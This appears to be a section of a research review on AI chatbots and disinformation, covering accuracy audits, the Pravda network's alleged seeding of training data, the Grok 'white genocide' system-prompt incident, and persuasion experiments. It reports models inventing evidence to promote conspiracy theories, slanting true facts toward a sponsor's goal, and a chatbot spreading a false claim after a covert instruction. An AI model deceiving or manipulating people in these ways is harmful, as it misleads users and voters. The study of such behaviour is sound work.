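NewsGuard draws its questions from a catalogue of claims it has already shown to be false, while the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC tested chatbots with ordinary news questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated opinion from fact, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

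Sourcing was the most common problem in the EBU and BBC study. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for every other assistant. An answer that credits a true statement to the wrong broadcaster counts as a failure here, even if it doesn't give the reader a false belief about the event.

In 2026 the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions, some of them about elections, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). It repeated the test in May, but its public summary gives no overall rate for that round.

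| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Ordinary news questions | Any significant problem | 45% |
| EBU study, as reported by ASIS | The same questions | A major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Forum AI, in News Times, 2026 | Election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten known false claims | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
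| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed claims, each asked two ways | Not fully debunking the claim | About 25% |
| Abu-Fadel, on the NPR test | The same questions | Not challenging the claim at all | 7% |
| *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* | 63 fabrications | Repeating the claim | 3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how strictly each audit graded the answers. NPR's test gives a rate of either 7% or about 25%, depending on whether the muddled answers count. In the fact-check study, another 16% of responses left the truth unclear. In one of NPR's muddled cases, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer cast doubt on the story only in the sixth paragraph, which many readers would not have reached.

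A chatbot's error rate should also be compared with that of ordinary search. The chatbots did better in NPR's test, where the relevant links on the first page of search results offered nothing but false information in 18 of 120 cases (15%). The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, which is a reasonable criticism because audits of false claims are designed to cover the topics on which chatbots are most likely to fail.

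### The dispute over the Pravda network

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites a count of over 3.6 million articles published by the network in 2024, yet The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably trying to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that 33% of responses repeated them.

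In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue that gaps in reliable coverage explain such results better. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

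All 34 answers with Pravda links came from narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or the researchers' own questions about details found only in Pravda stories. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for all kinds of questions. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

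Their inference is weakened by the fact that deliberate seeding would also produce citations mainly on obscure topics. A planted page should have the most influence where few reliable pages compete with it, as in the Ulvexa example. The researchers accept that they can't rule out deliberate seeding, but they think it unlikely because Pravda mass-translates pro-Kremlin content on every subject instead of concentrating on neglected ones. Citations also show only what a chatbot found by searching, and a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything.

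The evidence on training is incomplete. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research lab at the Atlantic Council, examined Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny part of its billions of pages, and developers filter the archive before use. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a Russian state article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model continued the text almost word for word. It could not do the same for a site from the Doppelganger operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Most Pravda content is too recent to be in this model's training data.

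Turning off web search would help show whether a chatbot's false claims come from search results or from training. If a new model still repeated a claim found only on Pravda sites, but a model trained before those pages appeared did not, the new model probably learned the claim in training. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model on data that differed only in whether it included the Pravda pages. This filtering is feasible, since TildeOpen's developers already exclude the network's domains from training.

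Researchers could take a chatbot with search switched on, publish a reliable article on a neglected topic, and see whether the false answers disappear. They could also block Pravda's pages and see whether the chatbot cites another poor source. If it does, the gap in coverage matters more than Pravda does. Establishing what the network's owners intended would take other evidence, such as internal documents. Even if they were trying to groom models, their few successes might be due to missing coverage.

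### Grok and the "white genocide" replies

The company that runs a chatbot can also introduce a false claim through the system prompt, the hidden instructions it normally places before every conversation. Editing these instructions changes the chatbot's answers without any new training.

For several hours on May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that one reply went to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorization, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change bypassed the company's code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue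 Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

Grok's reply to one user was that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", SpaceDaily reported. xAI confirmed that there was an instruction but said the company had not approved it. Grok's reply can't establish who was responsible, because a model can generate a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the company did not disclose the exact change or who made it.

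The next day Grok appeared to work normally and refused to discuss the conspiracy theory. The false replies were therefore more like those of a model told to mislead than like honest mistakes. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and monitor Grok around the clock, but in July it had to remove another instruction after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Users noticed the May change quickly because the claims turned up in conversations about baseball. A covert instruction that affected only answers to political questions would have been much harder to notice.

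## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a false claim

Researchers usually test whether a chatbot changes people's beliefs by asking participants to rate a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they exchange several messages with the chatbot. They randomly assign each participant to a chatbot that argues for one side. The groups should therefore be alike at the start, so a difference between them at the end can be attributed to the conversations.

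Ratings can also drift when people answer the same question twice, so some experiments include a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Others leave it out because earlier work found almost no change in people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Most studies collect the second rating within minutes, so they measure the immediate effect on people who have agreed to pay attention.

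### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of this kind with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and an AI model restated it in one sentence. Only people who rated that sentence between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue, so that their ratings had room to rise or fall. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

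The chatbot then either promoted the theory or debunked it. In three of the four studies, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side. The conversations were short, with participants writing about 120 words in total and the chatbot writing between 820 and 2,580 on average, depending on the study.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that lacked almost all of its safeguards. Promoting raised average belief by 13.6 points, from a starting level of about 55, and debunking lowered it by 12.1. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Any true advantage was probably no more than about one point for debunking or about four for promoting.

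Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o and found similar effects. Promoting the theory shifted belief by 11.9 points, and debunking it shifted belief by 12.9. The standard model's safeguards made no detectable difference, since both versions of the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where they were told to.

The averages don't show how the changes were spread. In Study 1, 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of the promoting group. Promoting mostly persuaded people that the theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon it.

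As a correction, everyone in the promoting group then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second copy of GPT-4o that had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in Study 1 and 15.4 in Study 2, to below its level before the first conversation. One participant in Study 2 rated their belief that the government controls behaviour with chemicals sprayed from aircraft at 49 before the first conversation, 99 after it, and 10 after the correction.

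These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, addressed the exact claims participants had read, and came after the researchers told participants they had probably been misled. People who encounter an operative's chatbot get no such correction. The studies also did not follow participants over time, so either the promoted belief or the correction's effect might have faded later.

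### Restricting the model to accurate claims

Study 3 added an instruction that the model must always use accurate and truthful claims. Promoting the false claim now raised belief in it by only 4.55 points, while debunking it still lowered belief by 10.98 points. Of the checkable claims the model made when promoting, 5.9% were false, compared with 22.8% in Study 2.

The effect shrank for two reasons. In 14.8% of the conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory, it did not argue for it. Often it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and in these conversations belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it did as instructed but was less convincing, with about 64% of the standard model's effect.

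Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failures to comply, but their figures imply that weaker arguments contributed at least as much. For the overall average to be 4.55, the conversations in which the model complied must have raised belief by about 7.8 points. Weaker arguments would then account for about four of the seven points lost, and failures to comply for about three. This split is rough, because the theories the model was willing to promote may have been easier to defend.

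The truth constraint gave GPT-4o no new information about any theory, so the model must already have been able to distinguish its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones, at least to some extent. It had not been using that ability when it was allowed to invent evidence. An instruction like this can restrain a model told to mislead, but it would do much less for a model that has its facts wrong. An operative who writes the instructions can also leave the constraint out, so it protects the public only if the developer builds it in.

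The result needs to be replicated. An earlier version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (January 2026) described all three experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. The revised version labels the Study 3 results exploratory and says the researchers never registered that study separately, although it followed the Study 2 plan with one change.

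### Misleading people with accurate claims

Promoting a false claim still raised belief in it under the truth constraint. Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, probably explains much of the remaining effect. A model that can't invent evidence can still select suggestive facts, omit the context, or combine two true claims to imply a false one. Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

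The researchers also looked at the quarter of promoting conversations in which the model's claims were most accurate. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, not far below the averages for all promoting conversations. The researchers had not assigned accuracy at random, so these conversations may have concerned theories with more real evidence.

More recent models slant true information without anyone telling them to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested 12 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4, on 160 scenarios. Each scenario had six facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, with three in favour and three against. Each model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another as, for example, an employee of an institution that wanted more people to sign up.

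The models changed the order and wording of the facts but rarely dropped unfavourable ones. To measure order, the researchers scored each pair of one favourable and one unfavourable fact 1 if the favourable fact came first, 0 if it came second and ½ if they appeared together. When the models had a goal to serve, the average score rose by 0.06 for GPT-5.4 and by 0.17 for DeepSeek v4 in its extended reasoning mode. A second AI model rated the wording from −1 (against the institution's goal) to 1 (in its favour). Describing a cost as "just $8,900", for example, could raise the rating. The average wording rating rose by 0.20 and 0.30 for the two models respectively.

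These changes are modest, and many readers would expect them in a sales brochure. Giannouris and colleagues measured only the text, so it isn't known whether the slanted summaries would have changed anyone's decision. Their results do show that checking a summary for omissions would miss most of the slant.

### Newer models from four companies

In Study 4, Costello and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with four newer models, all of which kept their normal safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. The table compares these models with GPT-4o on the task of promoting a theory.

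| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False share of its supporting claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Study 2) | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with truth constraint (Study 3) | 85.2% | 5.9% | +4.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in 15.6%. People who talked to it believed the theory less afterward. It behaved as though it had been told to be truthful, although its instructions allowed it to make false claims. OpenAI had evidently built a model that resists this kind of request, but the other three companies' models mostly complied.

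Those three models were also effective at debunking. Gemini moved belief further when debunking (25.3 points) than when promoting, whereas Claude (17.1) and Grok (18.5) moved it somewhat further when promoting. Their effects in both directions were generally larger than GPT-4o's. This may be because the newer models are better, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation, and the participants were on average more than ten years younger than those in Study 2.

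Among the three compliant models, those with a larger share of false claims had a smaller effect on belief. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't suggest that a chatbot becomes more persuasive by making a larger share of false claims.

Refusals seem to depend heavily on the subject. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A general lack of safeguards therefore can't explain Claude's willingness to promote conspiracy theories. One plausible explanation is that its developer trained it to refuse obviously dangerous requests, and that asking for a false story about the moon landing did not count as one.

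### Believing a theory and sharing it

Participants in Study 4 also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. The researchers counted someone as willing to spread the theory if the post supported it and the rating was above 50.

Debunking cut the share of people willing to post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points. When the chatbots promoted the theory, the share willing to post in support rose by only 8.8 points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

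In conversations where the model did what it was told, debunking a theory shifted sharing about three times as much as promoting one. The paper gives a ratio of 28 to 1 for all conversations, but that includes conversations in which GPT-5.2 was told to promote a theory and argued against it instead. The smaller ratio better reflects how people respond to the two kinds of argument.

Costello and colleagues think that people are more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The gap between promoting and debunking also appeared among people whose own belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction, which fits this explanation. However, nobody published anything, and a false belief can matter even if it is never posted. For example, a voter who believes a false story about a candidate can act on it when voting.

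### Conflicting results on how people rated the chatbot

In Study 1, participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in generative AI rose slightly more after talking with it. Study 2 produced similar ratings. The debunking chatbot's lower ratings are understandable, because it contradicted participants about theories they had chosen and half believed.

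The last paragraph of the paper's results reports the opposite. In the pooled compliant conversations from all four studies, overall ratings were 0.23 standard deviations higher for debunking, and trust was 0.09 higher. The two findings are hard to reconcile. Studies 1 and 2 supplied about half of the pooled conversations, and in those studies ratings were roughly a quarter of a standard deviation higher for promoting. To produce the pooled result, the other half would have to favour debunking by around 0.7 standard deviations, and the paper describes no effect of that size.

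A simpler explanation is that the sentence names the wrong group. The pooled figures are close in size to those from Studies 1 and 2, which both found a gap in trust of 0.09 in favour of promoting. The abstract and the discussion also state that people preferred the promoting chatbot. Unless a correction shows otherwise, the separate results from Studies 1 and 2 are safer to rely on, though they cover only GPT-4o.

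### Why the most persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion on a far larger scale, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated political opinions, such as support for a policy. Most of these opinions are neither true nor false, but a model can argue for them with true or false claims.

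On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after people had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers told the models to use one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Supplying facts and evidence worked best and was 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. However, when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

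The researchers then used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the chatbot's underlying model, training and instructions. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they are products of the averages above them.

| | All settings | Most persuasive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
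| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | About 0.9 | About 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | About 4.7 | About 15.5 |

The most persuasive settings also contained about 11 additional accurate claims per conversation, which could explain why they were more persuasive. The third row therefore doesn't show that falsehoods persuade people better than facts.

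To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues compared all the conditions in their experiments using an equation of this form:

effect on opinion = *a* + *b* × (all claims) + *c* × (inaccurate claims)

If the total number of claims stays the same, each additional inaccurate claim replaces an accurate one, so *c* measures the effect of that replacement. If being false made a claim more persuasive, *c* would be above zero. It was not significantly above zero in any of the three studies.

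The analysis doesn't find that being false makes a claim more persuasive. False claims can still do harm, because each one adds one to the total, and if *c* is zero, it persuades as well as a true claim.

Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasiveness did not change significantly, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from a version of the Llama models that they trained on persuasive conversations. Its claims became 4.9 points more accurate, and it was about as persuasive as before.

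The inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. A model that has to supply more than 20 facts on one policy may run out of facts it has learned well. Apart from that one condition, the researchers had asked the models to persuade and not to lie, and a fact-check of the finished text can't show whether a model had reason to think a particular claim was false.

### An assistant that is wrong every time

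In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to ignore an unreliable chatbot. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct.

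On the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the right answer, always argued for the wrong answer or, in some experiments, argued for each one half the time. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Switched, if the assistant had been right four times | Switched, if it had been wrong four times |
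|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not make the assistant less persuasive. The 48% in the last row is in some ways more striking than the 89% in Experiment 2, where people had been close to guessing. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Almost half of the people who had been misled four times still gave up a correct answer they had felt nearly certain about. The difference between 38% and 48% was not significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes the assistant more persuasive.

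Conversation was important to this effect. When the assistant stated the wrong answer in one line, without an argument, fewer than one in five people who got no feedback switched.

Even after feedback, participants in Experiment 1 often followed the assistant that was always wrong. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, yet 61% of them adopted its answer on the fifth question. On average, participants thought accidental error and deliberate deception were about equally likely to explain its wrong answers, although the researchers had told the model to argue for those answers.

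These figures are probably near the upper end of what a chatbot can achieve. The participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates who earned nothing for a correct answer, and few people have strong feelings about a physics puzzle. People might be harder to persuade when a claim conflicts with their political loyalties. But few people who ask a chatbot about a rumour find out soon afterwards whether its answer was right, so the rows without feedback may be closer to everyday conditions.

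The researchers had an AI model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, including those with human advisors in a fourth experiment. Only 51 contained misleading statements without any false ones. Models seem to palter rarely when they are allowed to lie, so the paltering in Costello and colleagues' third study may have been a response to the truth constraint. However, people who labelled a sample by hand often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so the AI model's labels may have missed some cases.

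### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Costello and colleagues found that when a chatbot could invent evidence, it changed average belief no more by arguing for true claims than by arguing for false ones. If true claims were easier to defend, the spread of persuasive chatbots would be less worrying, because honest chatbots would tend to be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues could not test this advantage directly, since most of their statements were matters of opinion.

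Jones and colleagues did find an advantage for the truth, but only with some people. They pooled 677 conversations in which an AI model disagreed with the participant and the model's record could not have affected the result. The model persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. Nearly all of this gap came from people who were confident in their own answer. The researchers estimated the advantage at about one percentage point for participants who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. One-line hints produced no advantage, so it seems to depend on hearing the argument.

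This may explain why Costello and colleagues found no advantage for the truth. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, 0% confidence means complete uncertainty, so a belief rating of 50 out of 100 corresponds to 0%, and a rating of 25 or 75 to 50%. The conspiracy studies only included people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and in that range the truth had almost no advantage in the quiz. The tasks were different, so the match may be partly luck, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

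The advantage also mainly helps people who are already confident in a correct answer, but people usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of. People who were right became much harder to talk out of their answer as their confidence rose, while confidence made less difference to people who were wrong. High confidence was a poor sign of being right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

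Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a two-choice quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of the answers. Participants chose Claude's answer 88.61% of the time when it was right and 45.67% when it was wrong. This gap overstates the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many participants would have chosen the right answer anyway. Those choices count as agreement when Claude was right and resistance when it was wrong.

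If people working alone answer a share *s* of the questions correctly, Claude's arguments raised the share of correct answers by 88.61% − *s* when it was right, and the share of wrong answers by 45.67% − (100% − *s*) when it was wrong. The two effects are equal if *s* is about 71%. If people alone would score 60%, Claude moved about 29 points towards the truth when it was right and 6 points away from it when it was wrong. If they would score 80%, the figures are about 9 and 26 points. We therefore can't tell which effect was larger without knowing how people score alone.

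Even the advantage that Jones and colleagues found for correct answers may not come entirely from their being correct. A model that argues for a correct answer is usually arguing for what it would have said anyway, and it may be better at that. In their experiments, the AI assistants conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended a right one. The hardest case was a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10. It was half that size on day 9, and models that had to argue for day 5 conceded 54% of the time.

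Without the conversations in which the model gave up, the overall advantage of true answers was not quite statistically significant, although true answers still did better among confident people. In the fourth experiment, which dropped the sourdough question, GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations. It persuaded people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The gap was much wider for human advisors with the same task, who persuaded people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. They did worst when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected at the start, succeeding only 26% of the time.

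## Experiments on AI-written articles, fakes and trust in real news

Influence operations and campaigns mostly produce articles, posts and videos, which people read or watch without talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found a short written message less persuasive than a conversation with the model that wrote it, but messages are much easier to spread. Experiments on such content usually show people one item and then ask what they believe. Some also test whether people still believe genuine news.

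### AI-written propaganda

An early test used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles from covert Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each subject. They gave it the original's main point in a sentence or two, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

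Participants said whether they agreed with the main points of four of the original articles, without having read anything about them. They then read articles on the other two subjects and answered the same question.

| What people had read | Agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
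| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better prompt | 52.7% |

After a little human editing, the difference from the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. The last row overstates GPT-3's performance because the researchers used the survey results to pick its best article on each subject. Luck probably accounts for some of its lead, and the original articles had no such advantage. A propagandist would also need a similar survey to know which article to pick.

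The topics included sanctions and oil in Syria, on which few Americans have firm views, and participants answered right after reading. Goldstein and colleagues describe several of the main points as false or debatable, so a rise in agreement did not always mean that participants had formed a new false belief.

Later evidence is consistent with this. Wack and colleagues found that DC Weekly's articles were about as persuasive after the site adopted AI as before, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-written text matched the work of human experts. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans saw messages by GPT-4o in favour of little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Support rose by 9.74 points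 out of 100. The researchers had first corrected any factual errors, so the messages persuaded people without false claims. AI probably helps propagandists mainly by making text cheaper, rather than more persuasive.

### Telling machine text from human text

In an experiment with 697 people, described in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, participants could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. They also recognized false tweets as false slightly less often when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, compared with 0.92 for tweets written by people).

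*Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news* (2024) found the reverse with news stories. Participants rated AI-written fake news about 20% lower for truthfulness than human-written fake news. The paper suggests that the type of text matters because grammatical mistakes, which make readers suspicious, are common in human tweets but rare in news stories.

More recent figures come from JudgeGPT, a website where people rate short news texts on whether they are fake and, separately, on whether a machine wrote them. The two need separate scales because a machine can write a true report. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, analysed 918 ratings from 154 people and found no significant difference between human and AI text on either scale. Readers rated GPT-4's writing as more human than any other model's. The same team's *Can Humans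 Tell?* (2026) analysed 2,318 ratings from 1,054 people and found no such lead, with all six models rated about the same.

These results deserve only limited weight. About 98% of the texts in the larger dataset were machine-written, so it is a poor test of whether people can recognize human writing. Most participants were educated Europeans, and the models are now old. The numbers also conflict, since the paper's minimum of five texts per person would require at least 5,270 ratings. Both papers report the same correlation, 0.35, between familiarity with fake news and skill at identifying the source, so the second figure may not be a new result. Loth's (2026) dissertation, *The Indistinguishability Threshold*, puts readers' accuracy near 50%, but it relies on the same platform.

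Readers are probably poor at recognizing AI text, and newer models are unlikely to have made it easier. Even if readers could recognize it, they would not know from the style whether a claim is true.

### Fake videos of politicians

In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested how 2,085 people reacted to fabricated evidence that an innocent politician was involved in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos lowered people's opinion of the politician and their intention to vote for that person, while text-only fakes did not. The effect was the same whether the video was a deepfake, made with AI, or a "cheapfake", made with ordinary editing. Fact-checks by journalists reduced the harm.

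Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, found that people believed deepfakes about as readily as false text or audio. The two findings are compatible because this experiment measured credibility, while the other measured damage to a reputation. A video could hurt a politician more than an article does, even if people are no more certain that the video is real.

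### What an "AI-generated" label changes

The EU's AI Act calls for labels on AI-generated content. To test such a label, Gallegos and colleagues told some participants that an expert AI model had written a message about a policy, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of the first group believed the label, but their support for the policy rose about as much as that of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, and the results make it unlikely that the label reduced the message's effect by more than about 1.7 points. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Calling the model an "expert" may have offset some distrust.

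In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an AI label made people rate a text as less accurate and reduced their interest in the policy it described. Their support for the policy did not change significantly, so people can apparently trust a text less and still accept its argument.

Labels have had more effect on factual claims in posts with images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's main claim by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average reader to about the 44th percentile of readers who saw no label. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. In an earlier test described in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), people took "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them, but understood "AI Generated" as a description of how the content was made,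 which may explain why "Manipulated" had a larger effect.

Labels describing how content was made can also mislead, because they apply to true content too. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. Participants assumed that AI had done all the work, although a journalist may use it only for a draft or a translation.

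AI labels may make people trust unlabelled content more than they should. Earlier research on fact-checking found that when a platform labels only some false stories, people believe the unlabelled ones more. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a similar result for images. AI labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, but they made people more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. The fake Israeli institute might have benefited from a labelling rule because it copied nearly all its articles from elsewhere.

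Labels also affect trust in the source. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. An honest newsroom could therefore lose readers' trust by using a label that a disinformation operative would leave off.

### When people stop believing true news

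Warnings about AI fakes can reduce belief in false news but still do harm if they also reduce belief in true news. Suppose people believe 70% of true items and 30% of false ones before a warning, and 60% and 20% after it. Truth discernment, the gap between the two, is still 40 points, so people have become more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false.

Whether this change helps depends on how much of the news they see is false:

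| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True items believed | 70% | 60% |
| False items believed | 30% | 20% |
| Truth discernment | 40 points | 40 points |
| Correct judgements, if half the items are true | 70% | 70% |
| Correct judgements, if 95% of the items are true | 70% | 61% |

In the last row, out of every 1,000 items, people reject 95 more true ones and only 5 more false ones. That row is closer to ordinary life, since most news people see is accurate.

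*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern among 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched the same tools make a poem and a picture about a car built of potatoes, and a third saw no video. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four AI-generated and false, and said whether each event had happened.

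People who watched the disinformation video had 1.16 times the odds of calling an item fake compared with people who watched no video. If people had otherwise called half the items fake, that would raise the share to about 54%. The increase was similar for true and false items. The art video produced a smaller increase that was not significant, but the two video groups did not differ significantly.

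The researchers measured people's ability to tell true from false with a score called *d*′:

*d*′ = *z*(share of true items believed) − *z*(share of false items believed)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A *d*′ of zero means guessing. In the toy case, *d*′ would be 1.05 before the warning and 1.09 after it. The Canadian participants averaged 0.15, so they could barely tell the items apart, and neither video significantly improved their score.

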